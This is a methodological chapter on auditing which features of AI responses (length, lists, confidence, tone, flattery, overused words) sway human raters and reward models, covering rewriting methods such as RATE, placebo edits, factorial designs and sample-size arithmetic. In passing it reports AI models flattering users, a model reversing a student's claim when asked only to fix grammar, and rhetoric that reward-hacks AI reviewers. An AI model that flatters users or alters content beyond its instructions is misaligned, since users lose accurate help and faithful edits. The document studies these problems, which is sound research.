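Editing by hand gives the most control. A person can soften one claim without touching the facts around it, and can skip a prompt where the edit would be silly. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared how 86 students revised their own essays on self-driving cars with how three language models revised the same drafts after receiving the same feedback. The students' changes were smaller and more varied, while the models pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the claim by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This is only indirect evidence for hand edits, because the students were improving an argument rather than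 changing one feature. Hand edits are also slow and depend on the editor's habits.

A rule-based edit follows a fixed procedure, such as deleting the symbols that make text bold. It changes nothing else, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But few features are this simple, and the result can read badly. Deleting bullet symbols, for example, can leave a column of fragments. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a compromise in which a language model rewrites one phrase while the surrounding text stays fixed. Its example is changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly", which swapping single words for their opposites would not produce.

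Features such as tone or complexity run through a whole response, so changing one usually requires a language model to rewrite all of it. This is cheap (Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice), but a full rewrite also gives the model the most opportunity to change other things.

Regeneration has a model answer the same prompt under different instructions, which the rater never sees, rather than editing an existing response. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They used a similar pair of instructions to vary complexity. The responses read naturally, but their content can change too. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The cautious answers also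 tended to be shorter, and the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, probably because they made fewer claims. Comparing win rates would therefore mix the effect of tone with the effects of refusals, length and accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis. This removes one difference between the cautious answers and those they are compared with, but it can create another, because the remaining cautious answers cover only questions the model was willing to answer cautiously. An auditor who discards a refusal should also discard the other response to that prompt.

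The narrowest edit that can change the feature is usually best. Regeneration is more useful as a second test of whether a result holds for text made in a different way.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed their method, RATE, for features that require whole-response rewrites. It accepts that the rewriter will make unwanted changes and tries to put the same ones on both sides of the comparison. Let R be a reward model's score, and let W be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. There are three ways to estimate the feature's effect:

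```
naive:    average R of originals with W = 1
          − average R of originals with W = 0

single rewrite:
  original has the feature:    R(original) − R(rewrite)
  original lacks the feature:  R(rewrite) − R(original)

double rewrite (RATE):
  original has the feature:    R(rewrite of rewrite) − R(rewrite)
  original lacks the feature:  R(rewrite) − R(rewrite of rewrite)
```

The naive estimate compares different responses, so it includes the effects of all their other differences. The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with its own rewrite, but it still includes the effects of anything else the rewriter changed. RATE compares the rewrite with a second rewrite made under the opposite instruction, as in the Task Rabbit example. The average of the RATE differences across all responses estimates the overall effect. The average for responses that originally had the feature estimates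 the effect on the treated, and the average for those that lacked it estimates the effect on the untreated.

One of Reber and colleagues' tests uses a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that did and left the others clean. These are the scores for two of the reviews:

| Original review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite |
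|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

For the first review, the single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. This difference comes from the original's typos, which GPT-4o corrected while changing the first word, and not from the vowel. The rewrite of the rewrite starts with a vowel again but has no typos, so the RATE estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across both reviews, the naive estimate is −2.4, the single-rewrite average is −1.0 and the RATE average is −0.05.

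The second review shows a subtler error. The rewriter changed its opening from "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". This changed a fact, though the score hardly moved.

Estimates from single rewrites can also look more accurate than they are. If the true effect is 0.2 and any rewrite improves the score by 0.3, the estimate is −0.1 when the rewrite removes the feature and 0.5 when it adds it. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.2 even though both estimates are wrong, so the two are worth reporting separately.

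### The two assumptions

RATE relies on two assumptions. To state them, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the feature W, properties Z that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and properties ξ that rewriting may change (such as grammar).

- **Off-target changes don't depend on direction.** After a rewrite, ξ has the same distribution whether the instruction was to add the feature or remove it.
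- **Off-target changes have an additive effect on the score.** The score is one amount that depends on W and Z plus another that depends on ξ, so a corrected typo is worth the same with or without the feature.

The cancellation then takes three lines. Call the two amounts f and g:

```
rewrite with the feature:     f(1, Z) + average g after rewriting
rewrite without the feature:  f(0, Z) + average g after rewriting
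difference:                   f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)
```

The last line is the effect of the feature alone. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded scores and independently sampled responses, RATE's estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the sample grows. They present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work and do not claim that rewriters generally satisfy them.

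### Testing the method on known effects

In the full version of the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of words with typos. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

A second experiment measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond to how positive a film review is, not its length. Reber and colleagues drew several sets of about 9,000 reviews, ranging from one with no relationship between length and sentiment to one in which every long review was positive and every short one negative. As the relationship strengthened, the naive estimate rose sharply, the single-rewrite estimate remained small but became increasingly negative, and the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

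The expected effect was zero in both experiments, so these results show that RATE can avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, but not that it measures a real effect accurately. A third experiment, on helpfulness, probably involved a real effect of unknown size. Reber and colleagues could only check that the estimate stayed roughly constant as they made helpful responses more likely to be complex, and a wrong estimate can also stay constant. An auditor could test accuracy by writing an artificial scoring rule that, say, adds one point for a list and subtracts half a point for each typo, then checking whether RATE recovers the one point.

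### How the assumptions can fail

Suppose a confident tone raises the score by 0.2, but the rewriter also deletes a useful caveat whenever it makes a response confident and adds one whenever it makes a response hesitant. If the caveat raises the score by 0.5, RATE compares a confident response without it to a hesitant response with it and estimates the effect of confidence as 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The estimate has the wrong sign, and more rewrites of the same kind won't correct it.

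Something similar happened to an answer about aluminum foil in Reber and colleagues' length data. The original and the longer rewrite both said that foil "will definitely" keep things from heating up in the sun, but the second rewrite, which shortened the answer again, said only that it "can". The original scored 0.079, the longer rewrite 0.095 and the second rewrite 0.104. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length helps this answer. RATE compares the two rewrites and suggests that length hurts, but those rewrites also differ in certainty.

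The wording of the instructions can cause the same problem. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to make pairs of responses for people and models to judge. To make a response vague, they instructed the model to cover a wider range of topics. To reverse this, they instructed it to cover the most relevant topic in more depth, so the two versions differ in breadth as well as vagueness. The printed instruction for reversing added structure is to remove language that agrees with the user, and it doesn't mention structure. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but it shows why auditors should publish and check both instructions.

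Additivity fails if an off-target change alters the effect of the feature. For example, a confident tone might raise a polished response's score by 0.4 but raise the score of one full of typos by only 0.1, because the confidence seems unearned. If the original responses have typos and the rewriter corrects them, RATE will estimate the effect as 0.4, which is correct for polished responses but too high for the originals the auditor started with.

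Reber and colleagues' proof also assumes that the off-target changes in the first and second rewrites are independent draws from the same distribution. Correcting typos doesn't bias the estimate, because the first rewrite leaves none for the second to correct. But if each rewrite loses a little content and this lowers the score by 0.1 points, the estimate will be 0.1 too low for responses that originally had the feature and 0.1 too high for those that didn't.

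Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of loss by having models make an edit and then reverse it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8 out of 100 for similarity to the original after one round trip and 80.9 after ten. GPT-4o, the model that Reber and colleagues used, scored 45.6 after one. These tasks were much harder than changing a response's tone, because they involved restructuring documents of several thousand tokens. Still, an auditor should compare the original response with the version that has been changed and changed back, since any difference between them comes from the rewriter. A close match doesn't by itself show that the rewriter made the requested change, because a rewriter that ignored both instructions would return a perfect copy.

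### Placebo edits and opposite edits

Another approach is to measure the effect of rewording that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers. They recommend a placebo paraphrase that alters about the same fraction of the text as the real edit, because larger edits tend to have larger effects.

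The similar percentages don't prove that gender had no effect. Paraphrases might change answers in all directions while gender changes them in one, and counting changes would miss the difference. A preference audit should therefore compare win rates, which show the direction. If adding confidence raises a response's win rate by 8 points and a placebo paraphrase raises it by 6, only about 2 points can be attributed to confidence.

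An auditor can also rewrite the same original in opposite directions, making one version more confident and the other less, and compare the two. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses this design to separate the direction of a change from the effect of rewriting. Each version is rewritten only once, so losses can't accumulate as they can in RATE. The design still fails if the rewriter makes different off-target changes in each direction. It also measures the gap between two altered tones, which may be wider than the gap between a typical response with the feature and one without.

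*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a suspected feature to the lower-scoring response in a pair and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes the first test if adding it raises the reward model's score, and the second if removing it lowers the score. For one reward model, 46% of the features that GPT-4o suggested passed the first test, 44% passed the second, and 36% passed both. If the rewriter improves every response it edits, features will tend to pass the first test and fail the second, so passing both is more convincing than passing either one alone.

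### Checks on each edit

Every edited pair should pass several checks before a rater sees it.

Researchers should check that an edit changed the target feature. Software can count lists or words, but people have to judge tone. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of raters score assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5. Their instructions for varying these features worked, but simpler answers also seemed less assertive, so the two features were partly linked. The check should therefore cover related features as well as the target.

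Automated checks are weakest at confirming that an edit preserved the facts. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always", and asked four language models whether the meaning was the same. They missed the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when another model had also reworded the surrounding text. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved one such rewrite and described the change from "often" to "always" as minor. Giving the models a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency and certainty reduced the errors by 24 to 76 points.

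With reworded text, DeepSeek approved 60 of 77 altered passages without the checklist and 1 of 78 with it. At these rates, if 10% of an auditor's edits change a fact and the checker approves every faithful edit, the share of approved edits with a changed fact will be about 8% without the checklist and 0.1% with it. Kaliutau didn't test how often the checker rejects faithful full rewrites when it uses the checklist, so an auditor should test the checker on both edits with known errors and edits known to be faithful.

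The auditor should check that length stayed the same in each pair where it was meant to, because an instruction to preserve length is not enough. Kaliutau asked for rewrites within 15% of the original length, and the median was almost exactly on target, but 16 of the 80 fell outside the range. If the target feature is detail, what counts as a failure depends on the earlier choice about whether length may grow with it.

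To check that the edit left other features unchanged, the auditor can measure the features from the earlier regression in both versions. If the confident versions also contain more numbers, the auditor can revise the editing instruction or report the difference. Even if all the measured features differ only slightly, the versions may still differ greatly on a feature that nobody measured.

The comparison assumes that both versions are equally fluent. To check this, readers who don't know the purpose of the edit can rate the fluency of each version separately and then guess which one was edited. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, raters may be reacting to signs of editing.

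**People reviewed a sample blind.** Reviewers should see the versions in random order, without knowing the target feature, and list every difference they find. A small sample can miss frequent failures. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), one researcher inspected ten edits of each simple type, such as changing American spelling to British, and found that all kept the original meaning. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of about 25%.

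If either version fails, the auditor should drop the whole pair and report which kinds of prompt lost the most pairs. Otherwise the result may apply mainly to responses that were easy to edit.

### An audit of accepted edits

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is a good model for this kind of review, although it studied text classifiers, not preferences. One of the classifiers' tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers often treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. GPT-4o removed these surface patterns, a program checked that they were gone, and a model from a different company, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the correct label had stayed the same. Edits that failed went back to GPT-4o with an explanation.

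A graduate-level reviewer then examined 100 edits that Qwen3-32B had accepted, five for each of ten features in two tasks:

| Task | Correct label preserved |
|---|---|
| Relationship between two sentences | 45 of 50 |
| Toxic comments | 49 of 50 |
| Both | 94 of 100 |

The edit removed the intended feature in 98 of the 100 cases. All five failures in the first task were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely". A lenient reviewer could have accepted them and reported 50 out of 50, but Ravuru and Srivastava counted them as errors and published the individual judgments. A strict count is more useful for a preference audit, because the difference between "never" and "rarely" could account for the whole effect in a study of confidence or certainty.

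The audit has limits that a larger one could fix. It used one reviewer, so it can't measure disagreement, and five edits per feature are too few to show which features are hard to edit. The margin of error around the 94% runs from about 88% to 97%. Preference data also have no single correct label to preserve, so a reviewer has to check everything a rater might care about. Ravuru and Srivastava note that an edit that removes a pattern can also change other properties.

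Whether a 6% failure rate is acceptable depends on the size of the effect. If each failed edit shifts the chance of winning by 40 points in the same direction, the bias is 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 points. This would hardly matter for a 20-point effect, but it could account for most of a 3-point effect. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate automated judges, also concludes mathematically that checks don't have to catch every error, but unwanted changes must be small relative to the intended one.

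### When the scorer is a person

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on models that give each response a number. People usually choose between responses instead, which affects the additivity assumption. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a response beats a fixed competitor. If the response would otherwise win half the time, the feature raises its win rate from 50% to 62%. If rewriting has also made the response more polished, adding 2 to the log-odds, the same feature raises its win rate only from 88% to 92%. The effects add up as log-odds, but the feature raises the win rate by 12 points in one case and 4 in the other. Auditors should choose competitors similar in quality to the edited responses, or analyze the results as log-odds.

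The auditor can show raters the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite side by side, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, so that no competing response is needed. But when two responses are nearly identical, raters pay more attention to whatever differs between them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as one reason people reacted differently to some features in the edited pairs than in ordinary training data. A preference measured this way may be weaker or stronger when raters compare two unrelated responses.

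A reward model can score the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite independently, but a person who sees all three will probably remember the earlier versions and notice the pattern. Each rater should see only one version.

An auditor also can't assume that errors which cancel for a reward model will cancel for people. The reward model's score barely changed when a girlfriend became an ex-girlfriend, but a human reader might care about the difference, and an expert might reject a response over a wrong dose that had little effect on the score. A useful check is to have raters compare some originals directly with their twice-rewritten versions. If they choose the rewritten version much more or less than half the time, rewriting itself affects their choices. An even split is less informative, because some raters may like the polish and others dislike it.

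## Running experiments on human raters

With existing comparisons, an analyst has to work out what else differed between the responses. In an experiment, the auditor creates the versions and randomly assigns them to raters, so the raters' tastes can't influence which version they see. The difference in their choices then estimates the total effect of whatever distinguishes the versions, which is the total effect of the intended feature if the editing changed nothing else.

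### Testing one feature

The simplest design is to show each rater two versions of a response side by side, one with the feature and one without. If the feature has no effect, each version should win half the time. Alternatively, each rater can compare only one of the versions with a competing response that is the same for all raters. The effect is then the difference between the two versions' win rates.

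Comparing the versions directly takes a quarter as many ratings as the competitor design for the same precision. With n ratings and win rates near 50%, the standard error is 0.5/√n for a direct comparison and 1/√n for the difference in win rate between two groups of n/2 ratings. However, the competitor design is closer to ordinary preference data, in which responses differ in many ways and nothing draws attention to a single change.

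### A factorial design for length, lists and confidence

A factorial design varies several features at once and includes every combination of them. Suppose an auditor wants to test length, lists and confidence. Each answer can be short or long, in prose or lists, and hesitant or confident, which makes eight versions per prompt. For each comparison, software draws two of the eight at random. (If it draws the same version twice, the auditor can count half a win for each side without paying anyone to read them.) These are invented win rates for each version against a randomly drawn one:

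| | Hesitant, prose | Hesitant, lists | Confident, prose | Confident, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42% | 38% | 48% | 44% |
| Long | 46% | 58% | 56% | 68% |

Political scientists call this kind of study a conjoint experiment. They typically ask people to choose between two candidates or job applicants whose attributes, such as age and education, vary at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the standard measure for these experiments, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as follows, in notation adapted here to lists:

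```
AMCE(lists) = E[ Ȳ(lists, other features) − Ȳ(prose, other features) ]
```

Here Ȳ is the average win rate over raters and competing responses, and E averages over the other features in the proportions the experiment used. In the table, lists lower the win rate by 4 points in both kinds of short answer and raise it by 12 points in both kinds of long answer. The AMCE of lists is therefore (−4 − 4 + 12 + 12) / 4 = 4 points. The same calculation gives 14 points for length and 8 for confidence.

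Because software assigns the features independently, the auditor can estimate the AMCE of lists as the win rate of all responses with lists minus that of all responses without them. A regression with one indicator per feature gives the same answer, and the standard errors should account for each rater making several choices. The method assumes that a rater's choice doesn't depend on earlier comparisons or on which side a response appears. An AMCE of 4 points means that lists win 54% of the pairs in which only one response has them. The measure that Movva and colleagues used for existing comparisons would give a gap of 8 points, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

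A feature's AMCE depends on the mix of other features in the experiment. The 4-point average effect of lists comes from an experiment in which half the answers were long. If 90% had been long, the effect would have been 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 4 = 10.4 points, and if 10% had been long, −2.4 points. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that makes these weights explicit and shows that the features of the competing response matter too. An auditor should publish the mix, and can reweight the results to match the answers the assistant actually gives.

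The sign of an AMCE also doesn't show whether most raters like the feature. If lists raise the win rate by 5 points among 60% of raters and lower it by 15 points among the rest, the AMCE is −3 points even though the majority likes lists. For this reason, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of job applicants, warns against reading its estimates as majority preferences.

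The main advantage of a factorial design is that it can show when a feature helps. In the table, the effect of lists is 16 points higher in long answers than in short ones. Detecting such a difference takes roughly four times as many ratings as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Under the stricter standard used in the job-applicant study, a difference counts as negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero.

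### Do raters like the words that AI models overuse?

AI models are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". One explanation is that raters slightly prefer text with these words and training amplifies the preference. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters have this preference.

The researchers first looked for words that training on human feedback might promote. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model complete 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from the first half of each. One was the base model, and the other had further training, including on human preferences. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in the other's. The further training also taught the model to follow instructions, so human feedback is the most plausible cause of the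 difference but not a proven one.

Juzek and Ward then had the further-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. They kept versions of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of 21 well-known AI words, such as "realm". They scored each remaining version on its words, giving more weight to words whose use had risen most. For each abstract they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and they selected 30 pairs with large differences in score and similar lengths. The average scores were 7.2 and 1.7, and the average lengths were 105 and 104 words.

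Technology companies often hire raters in lower-income countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from such countries, 90% of them in Africa. Each person saw 20 of the pairs, with left and right positions randomized, and said which abstract they preferred overall. Five other items checked their attention and English. Two of these contained an instruction, hidden in the middle of the text, to click the left button.

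| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|
| Excluded for completing fewer than 10 of the 25 items | 11 |
| Excluded for failing the hidden-instruction check | 158 |
| Excluded for answering too fast on five or more items | 18 |
| Kept | 213 |

The remaining participants supplied 4,039 usable ratings, about 135 per pair. They chose the version rich in the suspect words 52.4% of the time and the other version 47.6%. A chi-square test that treated every rating as independent gave a p-value below 0.01.

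Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. They report an estimate of 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, but this z-score tests whether the preference differs from 0%, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. The z-score implies a standard error of 0.524 / 33.2, or about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55%, so the result is consistent with raters having no preference.

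The two tests disagree because the pairs differed from one another. The variance between pairs was 0.006, which is a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. Juzek and Ward describe this variance as low, but the standard deviation is large compared with the average preference of 2.4 points. If the pairs' true win rates follow a bell curve, raters would prefer the version with fewer of the words in more than a third of pairs.

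Even a clear preference wouldn't prove that the words caused it. Juzek and Ward selected whole abstracts instead of swapping single words, so the versions in a pair could also differ in sentence structure, emphasis or content. They inspected the pairs and found no obvious pattern of this kind, but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Randomizing the positions doesn't help, because the words always appear with the rest of their abstract. A stricter test would replace "underscores" with "shows" in otherwise identical text.

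An unplanned result suggests that raters may react against words they recognize. They chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. An earlier, smaller study, Juzek and Ward (2024), *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found something similar. Its 607 relevant ratings from people in India showed no significant preference overall, but participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. In that study, ChatGPT had been told to include particular words, which could make an abstract worse. "Surpasses", for example, makes little sense if nothing in the paper surpassed anything. The 2025 study avoided this problem by choosing from abstracts that the model had written without such instructions.

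### How many ratings and how many pairs

The number of independent ratings needed to detect a departure d from 50% is approximately:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

d = 0.024:  n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.000576 ≈ 3,400
```

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options. With 4,039 ratings, Juzek and Ward's experiment appears large enough to detect a preference of 2.4 points.

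However, ratings of the same pair aren't independent, because everyone who reads it reacts to the same two texts. The correction is the one given earlier for repeated raters, with m now the number of ratings per pair and ρ the correlation between them. The reported variance between pairs suggests a correlation of about 0.006 / 0.25, or roughly 0.02:

```
1 + (135 − 1) × 0.02 = 3.68
4,039 / 3.68 ≈ 1,100
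```

The 4,039 ratings therefore carry about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. With that many, the chance of detecting a 2.4-point preference is only about 35%. More ratings of the same 30 pairs would hardly help:

| Pairs | Ratings per pair | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 135 | 4,050 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1,430 |
| 235 | 20 | 4,700 | 3,410 |
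| 740 | 5 | 3,700 | 3,430 |

Thirty pairs can't provide more information than 30 / 0.02 = 1,500 independent ratings, no matter how many people read the pairs. With 740 pairs, Juzek and Ward could have reached their target using fewer ratings than they collected. If new pairs are easy to make, an auditor should usually collect only a few ratings of each, unless the auditor wants to know which particular pairs produce the effect.

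Small samples are enough only to detect large effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human preferences on 100 edited pairs per feature. With one majority vote per pair, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

A factorial design uses ratings more efficiently when the auditor has several features to test. Detecting a 4-point effect takes about 1,225 independent ratings of pairs that differ on the feature. In the design for length, lists and confidence, half of all pairs differ on any one feature, so about 2,450 ratings are enough to test all three, compared with about 3,675 for three separate experiments.

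Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they become significant makes false positives much more likely. Molitor and colleagues provide confidence intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks, though they are wider at any given sample size. In many of their simulated experiments, these intervals let them stop early more than half the time and reduced the sample size by over 25% on average. An auditor can also stop when an estimate is precise enough, whether or not it differs from zero. This suits an audit better than stopping at significance, because a precise estimate near zero can show that a suspected feature has little effect.

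### Flattery

The largest recent experiments on a feature of AI responses concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two of these experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

In one experiment, 804 people each read a description of a personal conflict and imagined themselves as its author. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the author to be in the wrong. Participants then read one randomly assigned AI response in a 2×2 factorial design: the response either took the author's side or didn't, and its style was either friendly or machine-like. People rated the quality of responses that took the author's side 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97). In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict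 from their own lives with an AI model, and the difference was 0.46 points (0.27 to 0.66).

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the responses, which let them check whether a warm tone explained the results. Tone didn't seem to change how far participants thought they were in the right, but it did affect their trust. Friendly wording increased a response's perceived moral trustworthiness less when the response took the user's side than when it didn't. If all the supportive responses had also been friendly, the experiment couldn't have separated the effect of friendliness from the effect of support.

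In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told the sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other model to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the support. The written experiment had 804 participants but used only four conflicts. The effects held across all four, but testing many people on the same four conflicts can't show how people would react to others.

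Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a more natural comparison. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of the same model. One version received instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two received instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline received no such instructions. Participants rated the accuracy-focused version below the baseline on five-point scales:

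| Rating | Accuracy-focused minus baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | −0.78 | −1.03 to −0.53 |
| Satisfaction | −0.64 | −0.90 to −0.39 |
| Trust | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the baseline. Raters may therefore punish disagreement without rewarding extra flattery, although the baseline was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-focused version. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so the accuracy-focused version may have lost points for sounding cold. Varying agreement and warmth independently, as Cheng and colleagues did, would help separate their effects.

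In both studies, each participant saw and rated only one assistant, whereas preference training uses choices between responses. The design of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is closer to preference training. Participants talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, labeled A, B and C in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with.

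### Length in legal documents

In the experiment with lawyers described earlier, lengthening the weaker document cut the better one's win rate by about 27 points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 11 to 41 points, because only 12 lawyers took part.

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the better document's original advantage into a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q):

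```
before:  50 + Q + L = 70.3
after:   50 + Q − L = 43.7

L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points
Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points
```

By this calculation, length accounts for about two thirds of the 20.3-point advantage. The model assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. If the longer versions of the weaker documents also contained new analysis worth 5 points, the estimate of L would be 2.5 points too high.

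The experiment is also a before-and-after comparison, since each lawyer judged the original pair first and the altered pair later. If lawyers judged differently the second time for a reason other than length, the calculation would still attribute the change to length. Having some of them judge unaltered pairs again would have checked for this.

In the original pairs, the size of the length difference hardly mattered. The better document won 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart. The lawyers may have responded to which document was longer but paid little attention to how much longer. An auditor can test this by including several lengths instead of two.

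### Instructions, attention checks and the choice of raters

Raters may favor a response because of where it appears. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) randomly assigned people to read or hear responses and found effects of presentation order and of how far into the session a comparison came. Randomizing the responses' positions in every comparison prevents position effects from favoring one version, and randomizing the order of the comparisons does the same for fatigue.

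The instructions given to raters may change the effect that an experiment measures. To learn what raters prefer, an auditor should ask for an overall preference without hinting that the feature is good or bad. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about people, asked for an overall preference and didn't present more personalization as desirable. If the audit concerns labels that a developer has already bought, the auditor should instead reuse the developer's instructions.

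Even careful raters are inconsistent. When ten participants in the same study repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favored the same response 68% of the time. A rater who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time would match their earlier choices this often, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Inconsistency makes effects look smaller. If a feature changed such a rater's usual favorite in 10% of pairs, its win rate would rise by only 6 points instead of 10.

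Attention checks remove people who aren't reading, but they can also remove the behavior the auditor wants to study. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality. Their hidden-instruction check excluded about 40% of participants, probably including many who skimmed. If the developer's own raters skim too, the experiment may underestimate how much these words affect the developer's data. Cheng and colleagues' checks removed less than 4% of those who took them. It is best to report the result with and without the exclusions.

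With few raters, excluding one can change the result a lot. *ProactBench* (2026) compared two kinds of assistant response using eight raters. A speed rule set in advance excluded one rater, which raised the preference for one kind of response from 79.9% to 89.5%. Based on these figures, the excluded rater chose that kind in only about 4 of 20 comparisons. Someone clicking at random would usually choose it about ten times, so this rater may have preferred the other kind or misunderstood the task.

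The choice of raters determines whose preferences the experiment measures. Juzek and Ward tried to match the people who do annotation work, while Naveed and Fain recruited Americans, who may be more like an assistant's ordinary users. Language models are a poor substitute for either group. Hung and colleagues had five models answer as the participants in six published conjoint studies. The models sometimes predicted the direction of an effect correctly but were unreliable about its size and about differences between groups of people. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but an auditor would need human data to find out.

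Auditors should choose prompts as carefully as they choose raters, because the result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the experiment. They should first decide which kinds the feature makes sense for, then draw prompts of those kinds at random from real use. Small differences in wording may also affect ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful it would be to answer two prompts, each worded in two equivalent ways. Rewording significantly changed the ratings for one prompt, though such a small survey is weak evidence.

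### When the edit makes a feature conspicuous

A difference draws more attention when it is the only one between two responses. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) models this as a problem of limited attention. People divide their attention among the attributes shown in an experiment, so each one receives more than it would in real life. If those attributes normally account for 40% of what people consider, the model predicts that each measured effect will be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times its real-life size. Under some conditions, an effect can change direction, because altering one attribute can change which of the others stand out.

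Fu and Li found that across 67 experiments on hypothetical election candidates, a candidate's gender had a smaller effect when the profiles listed more attributes. They then randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to see two, four, six, eight or ten attributes. The effect again tended to shrink as the number grew, although it was unexpectedly large with eight. Raters of AI responses, unlike people shown these profiles, can always read the full text, so the distortion may not be the same size for them.

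Varying more features at once makes each one less conspicuous, but varying too many may lead raters to stop weighing them carefully. The job-applicant study used six attributes and eight comparisons per person, which earlier research suggests people can manage. Raters of AI responses have far more to read, so they may tolerate fewer. Auditors can also mix in unedited pairs to make the experiment's purpose harder to guess.

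The factorial design can measure the problem because it includes some pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use lists and others that also differ in length and confidence. If lists affect raters' choices much more in the first kind of pair, their prominence is probably inflating the effect, and the estimate from the more varied pairs is a better guide to ordinary preference data.

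## Measuring what passes through raters' perceptions

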